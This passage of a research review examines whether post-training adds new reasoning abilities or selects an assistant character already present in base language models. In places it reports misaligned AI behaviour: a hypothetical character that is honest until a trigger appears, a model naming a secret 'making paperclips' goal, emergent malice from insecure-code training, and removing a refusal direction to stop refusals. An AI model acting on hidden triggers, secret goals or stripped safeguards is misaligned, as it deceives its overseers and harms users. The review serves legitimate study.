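| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| DeepSeek's own R1 distillation | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | Muennighoff and colleagues |

The two teams' AIME scores for the same starting model differ by ten points, partly because one team averaged 16 random samples per problem and the other took a single greedy answer. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences in score are not meaningful, but the gain from fine-tuning is far too large to be noise.

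Both teams interpret their results much as Zhou and colleagues interpreted LIMA. Ye and colleagues propose that a few well-chosen solutions can show a model how to use its mathematical knowledge if it has learned enough mathematics in pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues think that their model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining and that their examples activated what it had learned. They cite the superficial alignment hypothesis as a parallel.

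The best support for this reading is that only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 data were correct. Training on them would be a poor way to teach mathematics, but it could work well for teaching a model to write out long working and check it. Muennighoff and colleagues also show that the checking needs little prompting. When the model generated the token that ends its reasoning, they deleted it and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added word and found three. Doing this repeatedly raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems.

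The choice of examples still mattered. Training on a random 1,000 examples from the pool of 59,000 behind s1 gave 36.7% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for s1. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, too close to s1's score to distinguish the two. In an experiment by Ye and colleagues, replacing easy training problems with past AIME problems raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 16 points, though some of that gain presumably came from training on problems from the same competition.

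### What the starting models already knew

Ye and colleagues also trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5 32B Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer Qwen2.5 model. They attribute the difference to the larger share of good maths and code in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. They also cite Llama 3, which by their figures was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning, about twice the 1.8 trillion tokens used for all of Llama 2's training.

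This is strong evidence that the effect of a small dataset depends on the model's earlier training. It doesn't show how much of the difference is due to pretraining, because the two Qwen models also had different post-training. Neither team measured how much synthetic material, such as solutions written by other models, Qwen2.5 was trained on. This matters to the hypothesis because a base model pretrained on millions of worked solutions has already had much of the training that used to come later. If such a model needs only 817 more examples, that is little evidence of what models can learn from ordinary web text.

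The examples also carry the results of other models' post-training. DeepSeek R1 and other reasoning models wrote many of the solutions for LIMO, and a Google reasoning model wrote those for s1. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and used R1 and other models to find those that even strong models often failed. A small dataset can therefore pass on a way of working that another model learned through large-scale reinforcement learning. LIMO and s1 show that a model can copy that way of working from few examples, up to a point, but they don't show that the original training was unnecessary. The model that DeepSeek itself distilled from R1 was trained on 800 times as many examples as s1 and solved several more AIME problems, though it had a different teacher.

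### What reinforcement learning can reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a harder case for the hypothesis, because the model has no solutions to copy. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for answer i is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

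Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. If every answer in the group is wrong, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The method can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes finds unaided, so one might expect it to make existing abilities more reliable and add few new ones.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

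pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in k = 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning had taught a model to solve new kinds of problem, its advantage over the base model should remain at high k, but the base model should catch up if the training had only made existing solutions more frequent.

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models on maths with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning alone. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, a trained model's initial lead of nearly 30 points disappeared as the number of attempts increased.

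Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves, on 2,000 competition-level problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. They recorded its scores as training went on:

| Training steps | Training problems: 1 attempt / 256 | New Omni-MATH problems: 1 / 256 | MATH500: 1 / 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
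| 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

The model improved substantially on new problems, with nearly all of the improvement coming in the first 150 steps. Over the same period, the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts barely changed.

### Did the base models really solve the problems?

With enough attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To account for this, Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 problems because a model could sometimes guess the answer without any working. They then read the successful solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The 7B base model had reached the right answer on seven of these. It had written at least one valid solution to five of them, and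 one other case was unclear. The trained model had reached the right answer on six and written valid solutions to four.

The sample is small, but coding tests, which a model can hardly pass by guessing, support the same conclusion. However, the coding comparisons started from tuned models, so they can't show what the models had learned from pretraining alone.

Some solutions from the base model Qwen2.5 7B resemble those of a reasoning model, even though it had not been through reinforcement learning. On a problem about 900 residents and their possessions, it calculated a negative number of people, wrote that this was impossible and started again. It is unknown whether it learned to do this from text written by people or by other models.

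Yue and colleagues go further and claim that every solution the trained model finds already exists in the base model. Their AIME results support this, since the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved. Their other evidence is weaker. The base model gave the trained model's answers low perplexity, meaning that it could predict them well, but they tested answers to only two problems. Perplexity is also an average over all tokens, so it can stay low even if the base model would rarely choose the few tokens on which the solution depends.

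They also claim that reinforcement learning leaves a model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Whether this happens depends on the length of training and the data. After about 150 steps with each of six training algorithms, the share of problems the 7B model solved at least once in 256 attempts was within about two points of the base model's, and on MATH500 it was slightly higher for all six. The decline was clearer by step 450, when the model had seen the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, its single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. This looks like overfitting to a small dataset, and it may be weak evidence about a long run on a large and varied one.

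Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could eventually take a model beyond its base model's abilities. When they sampled 32 answers per problem instead of 8, the score at high k improved slightly, but not enough to overtake the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side of the dispute, as its title suggests. A curriculum, which gives a model easier problems before harder ones, is at least a plausible answer to the difficulty with GRPO. Practice on easier problems can raise the chance of solving a hard one from almost zero to one in a few dozen attempts, after which the hard problem also produces rewards.

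### Imitation can go further

Yue and colleagues got a different result for supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning. They tested a 7B model that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen2.5 Math 7B on R1's outputs. It scored well above its base model at every number of attempts per problem that they tested. They conclude that a stronger teacher model can give a model ways of reasoning it did not have.

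This fits badly with the usual account of LIMO and s1, which also relied on solutions from stronger models. The same method is said to activate a latent ability in one case and add a new one in the other. Both claims could be right, since DeepSeek used vastly more examples. But the LIMO and s1 results are mostly single-attempt accuracy, which can't show whether an ability was latent or new. Muennighoff and colleagues did sample their starting model 64 times per problem and take the most common answer, and it still scored below s1. That shows only that its right answers were not the most common ones. It could still do well on pass@64, which counts a problem as solved if even one of the 64 answers is right.

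If DeepSeek's result holds more widely, it is the clearest exception in this literature to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Further training with ordinary next-token prediction, done after pretraining, extended the range of problems the model could solve.

### Better sampling from the base model

Pass@k is limited as a measure of ability because something other than the model has to pick out the right answer. Karan and Du's method in *Reasoning with Sampling* avoids this by producing a single answer from a base model. It uses only the probabilities the model already assigns, with no checker or further training.

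Karan and Du draw whole answers x with probability proportional to

p(x)^α,

where p(x) is the base model's probability for the complete answer and α is 4. Lowering the temperature has a similar purpose, but it sharpens one token at a time and ignores where each token leads. Suppose that one good solution has a probability of 40%, and two poorer ones have 30% each and share the same first word. At the equivalent temperature of 0.25, the model picks the shared first word 84% of the time, because 60% beats 40%. Under the new rule, the good solution wins 61% of the time, because no single rival is as likely.

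No computer can list all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the rule. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random earlier position, has the model rewrite everything from there, and keeps either the new version or the old one according to their probabilities. It does this ten times before moving on to the next block. On MATH500, the method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

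| Method | Qwen2.5 Math 7B: MATH500 | Coding (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, new sampling rule | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature alone produces two-thirds of the improvement that reinforcement learning brought on MATH500, and the new rule produces 87%. Much of the apparent gain in mathematical ability evidently comes from choosing among answers the base model already preferred. Greedy decoding helped untuned models in a similar way in the URIAL experiments.

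The coding comparison with reinforcement learning is less even than it looks, because the trained model had practised only on maths. The largest advantage Karan and Du report, nearly 60 points on coding, comes from a third model whose coding score had fallen from 21.3% to 13.4% during reinforcement learning. That drop made the trained version easier to beat, and the model was already instruction-tuned before the training. The results on the two Qwen base models are more convincing, though Qwen2.5 Math was built for mathematics and may be unusually easy to sharpen.

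Together with the pass@k results, this is good evidence that short reinforcement learning runs on maths mostly make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. This agrees with the Qwen Pilot Team's finding that the tokens the trained model chose were nearly always among the base model's top few.

Whether this vindicates the hypothesis depends on what counts as an ability. A person who produced one valid proof in 256 attempts, and could not tell which one it was, would not normally count as able to prove the theorem. The new sampling rule partly answers this objection because it raises single-attempt accuracy without a checker. Even so, training raised the accuracy of Yue and colleagues' 7B model on new competition problems from 10% to 28%, while the untrained model could reach 69% if someone else picked the correct answers from its attempts. Such a model still mostly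 lacks the ability to choose among its own answers, which would be odd to classify as style.

### Models trained heavily by reinforcement

Most of these experiments tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from 2023 to 2025 on problems with short, checkable answers. Developers now use much more computation for reinforcement learning, so some of the findings apply less well to current models than others.

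At any scale, a model trained with GRPO can't learn from a success it never has, but the measured ceiling depends on the length of the task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If reinforcement learning on shorter tasks raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model will complete the long task 60% of the time. For long tasks, making existing abilities more reliable can in practice amount to adding a new one, even when the base model could already do each step.

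The maths tests used by Yue and colleagues provide little evidence about such tasks, because each test requires a single response, which a checker judges once. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that training a model to act over many turns and learn from the results might produce reasoning that its base version could not.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base (2026)* reports that two newer public base models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-Base, can solve difficult problems without examples in the prompt, though often only in a small fraction of attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in older base models. But the AliceAI base model went through a "reasoning stage" before being tuned as an assistant. When a base model has had such training, comparing it with its tuned version does not show which abilities it learned from human text and which it learned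 by practising reasoning.

Outside researchers usually can't compare the leading closed models with their base versions, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base versions. OpenAI let Zhao and colleagues test the base version of GPT-4, but that model predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning. No public comparison covers the models that developers have trained most heavily with it.

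## From few examples to an existing character: the argument step by step

Most of the evidence so far concerns where abilities come from and how many examples it takes to bring them out. Some researchers also hold that the assistant's character comes from pretraining. On this character selection view, a base model learns from human text to portray a vast range of characters, and post-training selects one and strengthens it. Results with small datasets and prompts appear to support this view. The argument is that if three examples turn a base model into an assistant, the assistant must already have been there. This inference takes several steps, some much weaker than others.

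### What proponents claim

Janus, a pseudonymous writer, set out the background idea in "Simulators", an online essay of September 2022. The essay argues that a language model is a simulator. It can produce characters in text, such as an agent with a goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions, but it is not itself any of these. Scott Alexander illustrates the point in *Janus' Simulators* by retelling a story in which a user asked a model a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a clever one.

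Janus was writing mainly about models trained only to predict text. Alexander extends the idea to post-training and puts it strongly. He says that if developers punish the model for simulating bad characters, it will simulate good ones, and "now it only ever simulates one character, the HHH Assistant" (helpful, harmless and honest).

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, are more cautious. They describe a chatbot as a model playing a part or, more exactly, as a model with many possible parts, which the conversation gradually narrows down. They discuss only base models and say it is unclear how reinforcement learning affects this picture. They also take no position on whether a model represents the characters explicitly, and they deny that a base model has an authentic voice. Their paper therefore supports the claim that base models can portray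 characters, but contains little about what post-training does with those characters.

The fullest statement comes from three Anthropic researchers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, which they call personas, and that post-training refines its model of one of them, the Assistant. They claim no originality for this. Their formal version treats training examples as evidence about who the Assistant is. Written as a formula, it is Bayes' rule:

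P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × Π P(responseᵢ | promptᵢ, character).

The first factor on the right is how plausible the base model finds each character for the role of Assistant. The second factor is how well that character predicts the training responses. A polite response lowers the probability of every character who would have been rude.

*The Persona Selection Model* makes a weaker claim than its name suggests. It holds that training leaves a distribution over Assistants, which the conversation narrows further, and that the result need not be one coherent character. A language model can also learn new abilities in post-training, fall out of character, or portray the Assistant badly. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. They call their account a useful mental model, and several of the objections below apply more to stronger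 versions of the view than to theirs.

### The argument from small inputs

The inference from the earlier experiments can be laid out like this:

1. A small input, such as a short prompt or 1,000 examples, makes a base model behave as an assistant.
2. An input that small can't have built the behaviour.
3. So the behaviour was already in the base model.
4. What was there is a character.

Marks and colleagues base their case mostly on how models generalize from odd training data, on behaviour that developers apparently never trained for, and on models' internal states. They come closest to this argument when they cite a common view among developers, that post-training teaches little that is fundamentally new, as a reason to expect characters to explain most of what an assistant does. They add that nobody knows how true this view is, and they cite evidence for and against it. In one study, models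 struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

### A helpful answer reveals little about character

The opening premise is true if "behave as an assistant" means giving answers that a judge finds helpful. The experiments with LIMA, URIAL and narrow fine-tuning measured little else. Scoring one answer per prompt for clarity and depth can't show whether there is a stable character behind the answers.

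Some results even suggest that the character was missing. Han's prompted models politely declined to write an abusive roast in some samples and wrote it in others. LIMA, asked how to drug a neighbour's dog, answered as if it were a person who had drugged dogs. Hewitt and colleagues raised a base model's win rate with rules that almost eliminated the word "I", which seems unlikely to bring out a character.

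Shanahan and colleagues have a good illustration of how consistent behaviour can come from something that isn't fixed. Suppose that a chatbot plays twenty questions and the user asks it to think of an object. It doesn't choose one. It gives answers that are consistent with one another, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. A run of helpful answers may likewise fit many characters, with nothing in the model committed to any of them. (A person can hide a commitment too, of course, but a person can't usually be rewound and asked again.)

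The Bayesian formula makes the same point more exactly. For two characters A and B, taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ odds after training = log₂ odds before + Σ log₂ [ P(responseᵢ | promptᵢ, A) / P(responseᵢ | promptᵢ, B) ].

Each term in the sum is the evidence, in bits, that one example provides for A over B. If A is honest, and B is dishonest but writes the same responses as A until some trigger appears, each of LIMA's examples contributes zero bits, and the odds between A and B stay as they were after pretraining. The examples can still rule out characters who are rude or who ramble.

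A defender can reply that if a model reliably shows a trait that its post-training data don't determine, the trait presumably came from pretraining. Marks and colleagues give examples of this kind. Claude expresses distress at repeated harmful requests, although they know of no part of its training that would directly reward this. A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When the researchers began another model's private reasoning with a statement that it should not reveal its secret goal, the model gave the goal as "making paperclips", which is a familiar example from discussions of AI takeover.

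These are good reasons to think that assistants draw on human text where their training leaves gaps. They are much weaker evidence for a stable character. An AI that usually calls itself an AI but then describes its necktie has an unstable self-description, and the paperclip text began with a researcher telling the model that it had a secret goal. Part of the human manner is also deliberate. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version of the post, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to be conversational and warm.

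### Selecting a character or describing one

The next premise is that a small input can't have built the behaviour. This is doubtful because the input often describes the behaviour, as URIAL's rules and examples do. Shanahan and colleagues treat this as normal, since in their account the preamble of a dialogue prompt includes a short description of the role the model is to play.

URIAL's prompt is closer to specifying a character than to selecting one the base model already has. It resembles two pages of notes on a character's manners, morals and habits of speech, which specify the part even though the actor supplies the voice. When a base model with this prompt politely refuses to help with torture and suggests talking to someone, one of the prompt's three examples has already shown it how to do that.

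Some inputs contain no such description. Recipes and poems used as training data don't describe an assistant's values, and neither do Hewitt and colleagues' three rules. If a model adapted in one of these ways had consistent values and a settled account of itself, that would be strong evidence for selection, because the character could hardly have come from the input. But these experiments scored only helpfulness, so the character of the resulting models is unknown.

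### How many bits a character takes

"Small" also needs a standard of comparison. The calculation that follows is rough and doesn't come from any of these authors. Picking one item from a list of N equally likely items takes

log₂ N bits.

Picking one of a billion equally likely characters takes about 30 bits. If the characters aren't equally likely, picking one with prior probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a character to which the base model already assigns a high probability takes fewer. Thirty training examples would be enough to supply the 30 bits if each were twice as probable under the right character as under its rivals.

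The actual inputs are far larger. If a base model needs about 3 bits per token (a perplexity of 8), URIAL's 1,011 tokens come to about 3,000 bits and LIMA's 750,000 tokens to more than 2 million. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured programs ranging from about 4,000 bits to many millions, though these were for tasks such as maths and translation.

A character that isn't on any list can be described by its traits. Suppose that a hundred traits matter, such as candour, patience and willingness to break rules, and that each can take one of eight levels. Each trait then takes 3 bits to specify, so the whole character takes 100 × 3 = 300 bits. There are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, such characters, so nearly all of them have never appeared in any text. URIAL has room for ten times as many bits as this description needs, and LIMA for thousands of times as many.

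| Task or input | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Pick one of a billion existing characters | 30 bits |
| Set a hundred traits to one of eight levels each | 300 bits |
| URIAL prompt | 3,000 bits |
| LIMA dataset | 2 million bits |

An input of a few thousand bits is therefore small compared with the model's weights but not with the information needed to specify a character, so its size can't show that the character already existed in the model.

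The sizes of the inputs set only an upper limit on how much information they contain about a character. The actual amount is surely much smaller, because most of the text in both inputs is about subjects such as solar panels and cooking. The count removes an argument for selection but isn't evidence against it. An experiment could still make the argument work by using an input of 20 or 30 bits, perhaps one or two words, and finding a rich and stable character that those words didn't describe.

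The best defence is that a 300-bit description works only if the model has already learned what its terms mean. A network with random weights would produce noise from the same bits. The phrase "candid but tactful" can be short because the reader already knows what candour and tact are, how they conflict, and what tactful people do when they have bad news. In a model, that knowledge must come from pretraining, so nearly all of the character was there before the prompt.

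This reply is correct, and it rules out the idea that a prompt or a thousand examples could create an assistant out of nothing. But it shows only that the model already had the parts. A novelist who knows what stoics, beekeepers and gamblers are like can write a stoic beekeeper who gambles, and it would be strange to say that she merely selected him from characters she already had in mind.

### What "already there" can mean

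In one sense, a base model contains every possible character. The softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the model assigns some probability to any text. The claim that the assistant was already in the base model is therefore interesting only if it means that the model gave the assistant a reasonable probability or represented it as a unit.

Shanahan and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that, at any time, only a tiny subset of the possible characters has a probability significantly above zero. The distinction matters because Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so it can never raise one that starts at zero, and raising one that starts at 10⁻⁹⁰ takes a great deal of evidence. The difference between selecting a character and creating one shrinks as post-training has to supply more evidence.

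New abilities raise this difficulty for Marks and colleagues. They say the model learns in post-training that the Assistant knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, which no character in the pretraining text knew. One commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* objected that this is more than a shift among characters the model had already learned, unless raising a probability from zero counts as a shift. The objection seems right against the strict claim that post-training only selects an existing character, but it is weaker against the looser claim that post-training starts from an existing character and extends it.

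They also reject the strictest reading, that fine-tuning only conditions a predictor on evidence. Studies of internal representations have found some features that exist only after post-training, although in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. Many of these features relate to refusals, to questions about the model's emotions, or to the chat template. The small percentage is consistent with the selection view, but refusals and talk about one's own emotions are close to the centre of what people mean by an assistant's character.

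### Whole characters or recombined traits

The last premise is that the base model already had a character, rather than a stock of traits. Marks and colleagues argue for something like this, though their argument doesn't depend on small inputs. Predicting stories and forum threads requires a model to represent people who have goals and beliefs. Post-training then consists almost entirely of dialogues in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly have written the replies. Adapting the model's existing machinery for representing people is easier than building new machinery, so training probably adapts it. They compare this with how evolution turned one arrangement of forelimb bones into the arms, wings and flippers of different vertebrates.

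This is a plausible argument for reuse, but the comparison supports recombination and modification more than selection, since evolution didn't select the bat's wing from among the limbs of its ancestors. In the comments on the post, one reader predicted that heavy reinforcement learning would distort the Assistant until the distinction between it and the underlying model broke down. He agreed when asked whether he meant something descended from the Assistant that increasingly resembles no character in the pretraining text. If the selection view can include that outcome, it doesn't rule out much.

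Anthropic's aims for Claude also depart from the selection view. Marks and colleagues want Claude to be comfortable with being switched off, to coordinate with many copies of itself, and to be uncertain about its own nature. They note that such traits are rare in fiction, and they describe the document that sets out Claude's intended values partly as an attempt to create a new archetype, which post-training then draws out. If Anthropic has to write the archetype first, it is not relying on what human text happened to contain. But the plan to put stories about such an AI into the training text makes sense only if models learn whole characters from text, so it still assumes part of the selection view.

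### Three hypotheses

At least three accounts fit the observation that a small input produces assistant-like answers. On the selection hypothesis, the base model could already portray a character much like the assistant, and the input makes that character the usual speaker. On the recombination hypothesis, the base model had the traits, and the input assembled them into a combination that may be new. On the style hypothesis, the input changes wording and format, and leaves whatever determines the model's choices as it was. They make different predictions:

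| Experiment | Selection | Recombination | Style over an unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a cue too short to list any traits | A full, stable character appears | Only what the cue names appears, and the rest varies | The manner appears, and choices stay as they were |
| Train one trait | Other traits of characters who have it follow | That trait changes, and unrelated ones don't | Wording changes, and choices don't |
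| Train a combination that is rare in text | The model learns slowly or slips towards a familiar character | The model learns it about as easily as a common one | The model can voice it, but doesn't act on it |

There is no sharp line between selection and recombination, because traits in human text are correlated. People who write cruel jokes are more likely to approve of cruelty, so a model that stored only traits and their correlations would also change several traits at once. A character is then a tight cluster of correlated traits, and the two hypotheses differ on how tight the clusters are. The style hypothesis is easier to separate from the other two.

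*The Persona Selection Model* reports results on both sides of that division. When asked for a poem about cats without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 produced what looked like part of a data file, much as a base model might, so post-training had left much of the text predictor unchanged. But the researchers also wrote a user message in which a coin flip decides between an easy probability question and a request to plan the poisoning of a city's water. They stopped just before the result and let the model finish the user's sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" (the harmless task) 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

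A single word has hardly any style, so a change in style can't explain the coin flips. The result is evidence against the style hypothesis for a heavily post-trained model. It has no bearing on a base model with URIAL in its prompt, or on LIMA, for which the style hypothesis remains quite plausible. It also doesn't favour selection over recombination, since both allow training to change preferences.

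### Could the selection view have failed?

One commenter on the post complained that the selection view could have explained the post's evidence whatever the results had been. His example was a well-known experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it express malice on unrelated subjects. Marks and colleagues explain this result by saying that people who plant security flaws tend to be malicious. The commenter replied that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the view would also have seemed to succeed if the model had stayed harmless.

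One of the post's authors replied that many of the flaws in the training data look too blatant to be accidents. He added that the prediction is only about whether malice becomes more common, and that malice is still quite rare even in these models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one writer in a thousand is malicious, that careless writers outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1, and that everyone else writes secure code. Training on insecure code rules out the writers of secure code. Malicious writers now make up 1% of those who remain, ten times their original share, and more examples won't change this because both groups are equally likely to write such code. The view predicts that the malicious share rises, but it predicts the size of the rise only if somebody estimates the proportions beforehand. With different proportions, almost any increase would fit, so the critic is right to want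 surprising predictions made in advance.

Another commenter proposed an experiment to test whether a model can select a character that researchers have planted in its training text. Researchers would train a model on documents about an invented AI assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach. They would then train the model to say that it likes the beach, and ask it about sport. Hardly anything except John connects these three interests, so if the model also adopted his other tastes, it would have learned him as a unit. The commenter suggested adding a rival, Sam, who likes the beach, basketball and Dutch painting, and varying the number of documents about each. The experiment would not show whether models learn an assistant character from ordinary web text, which would require looking at base models directly.

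## Whether the assistant's character exists before post-training

Some researchers have looked directly for parts of an assistant's character in base models, because helpfulness scores can't show whether a base model can already portray that character. They have tested which requests base models refuse, what values they endorse, how they describe themselves, and how they represent characters internally. Most of this work uses open models of modest size. A possible confound in nearly all of it is that recent base models may have learned about assistants from text that earlier chatbots wrote.

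### Refusals by untuned models

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their tuned versions. They used greedy decoding and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the tuned models refused 90%. Both groups refused only about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to the harmfulness of the requests.

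The exact rate means little, because small changes to a prompt can greatly change a base model's behaviour. The prompts also labelled the speaker "assistant", and the researchers didn't try other labels. One commenter said a base model would probably expect a "henchman" to have fewer scruples.

They also looked for the mechanism. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers averaged these over 32 harmful requests and 32 harmless ones, and took the difference as a refusal direction, r. Adding a multiple of r to the base models' activations raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%. To remove the direction, they replaced each activation h with

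h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. This almost eliminated refusals in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. Directions taken from the tuned models also worked in the base models, so in these two families post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, is more informative because nearly all its pretraining text predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but bluntly and briefly, without the moral explanations typical of its tuned version. Removing the refusal direction didn't stop these refusals. Adding the direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model responds that it doesn't understand or can't help. They point out that LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could explain the difference.

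A comment on the post gives results for Pythia 12B, whose training text is public and predates ChatGPT. The model refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain template, and 100% with a two-sentence prompt describing an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. The prompt doesn't mention refusing, so this is close to the experiment needed to support the selection argument, in which a short cue brings out traits it doesn't mention. But many of the refusals were incompetent, and the comment gives no refusal rate for harmless requests with that prompt, so the 100% doesn't distinguish Pythia from a model that claims not to understand any request.

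### Values and personality

Questionnaires measure dispositions other than refusal, and tuned models usually score as kinder than base models on them. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares four base models with their tuned versions on benevolence, universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and agreeableness. The tuned version scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on the answer scale.

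Much of this change may come from the training data. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), supervised fine-tuning changed the agreeableness score of Llama 2 7B by 22.9%, and later preference training changed it by only 0.6%. The fine-tuning data contained far more highly agreeable examples than disagreeable ones, while the preference data were almost evenly balanced.

Other values move less, or in different directions. *DailyDilemmas* (2024) found that the tuned version of Llama 3 70B favoured joy and optimism more than the base model did when choosing between actions in everyday dilemmas, but its position on the cultural dimensions of the World Values Survey hardly changed. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested conflicts between personal preference and cultural norms. Post-training made Llama noticeably more willing to put preferences first and Qwen slightly more so, but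 it pushed DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norms. If every developer had found the same ready-made assistant in human text, we would expect more agreement. The results are still consistent with each developer having selected a different character.

Base models' questionnaire scores are hard to interpret. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning brought the largest improvement in the reliability and validity of personality profiles, and that the smallest Llama 2 Chat model did better than the largest Llama 2 base model. One reason may be that a base model has no usual speaker. Its answers mix those of all the people who might plausibly be filling in the form, so a middling score for agreeableness could come from an equal mix of very agreeable and very disagreeable people. A low score therefore shows that an agreeable assistant isn't the model's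 default character, but not that the model can't portray one.

Questionnaires have problems with tuned models too. In the 2025 comparison of four pairs, the correlation between models' questionnaire scores and a second measure of the same traits fell from 0.53 before post-training to 0.28 after.

### Who the model says it is

Self-description changes more sharply. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki and colleagues (2026) gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 open models, including 67 pairs of base and tuned versions. They conclude that post-training adds a permitted inner life of warmth, absorption and meaning, and suppresses first-person claims to experiences that the model still readily attributes to others.

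The models in that study could answer only with numbers on a scale, but Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, let base models write freely. She presented ten statements about inner life in five ways each, including as a plain question, as part of a story about a chatbot, and after telling the model that it had no inner life. She sampled 25 continuations of each version at many points in the training of two small models, Pythia 410M and OLMo 2 1B.

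At the end of pretraining, the speaker identified itself as an AI in 1.8% of OLMo's continuations. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 31.1%, and the rest of post-training raised it only to 33.8%. Across all pretraining checkpoints, 74% of the continuations in which the speaker identified itself as an AI came from the chatbot story. The base model could write an AI character when a story required one, but it almost never answered as an AI when asked a plain question about consciousness.

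The tuned model's self-description was also unstable. Asked whether it was conscious, it answered no in 23 of 25 samples. Told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes in 19 of 25. Asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 samples, with river walks and birdsong. Removing the chat template cut first-person references to being an AI from 33.8% to 5.2%. In this model, self-description as an AI seems to depend on the chat format rather than on a settled character. The model is tiny by current standards, though, and Šekrst cautions that larger assistants with more post-training might differ.

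### The assistant as a direction inside the model

Measuring a base model's activations may reveal a character that the model rarely displays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three tuned models to play 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five different prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. The researchers then averaged the model's activations over the responses that fitted the role, so that each role became one point in activation space.

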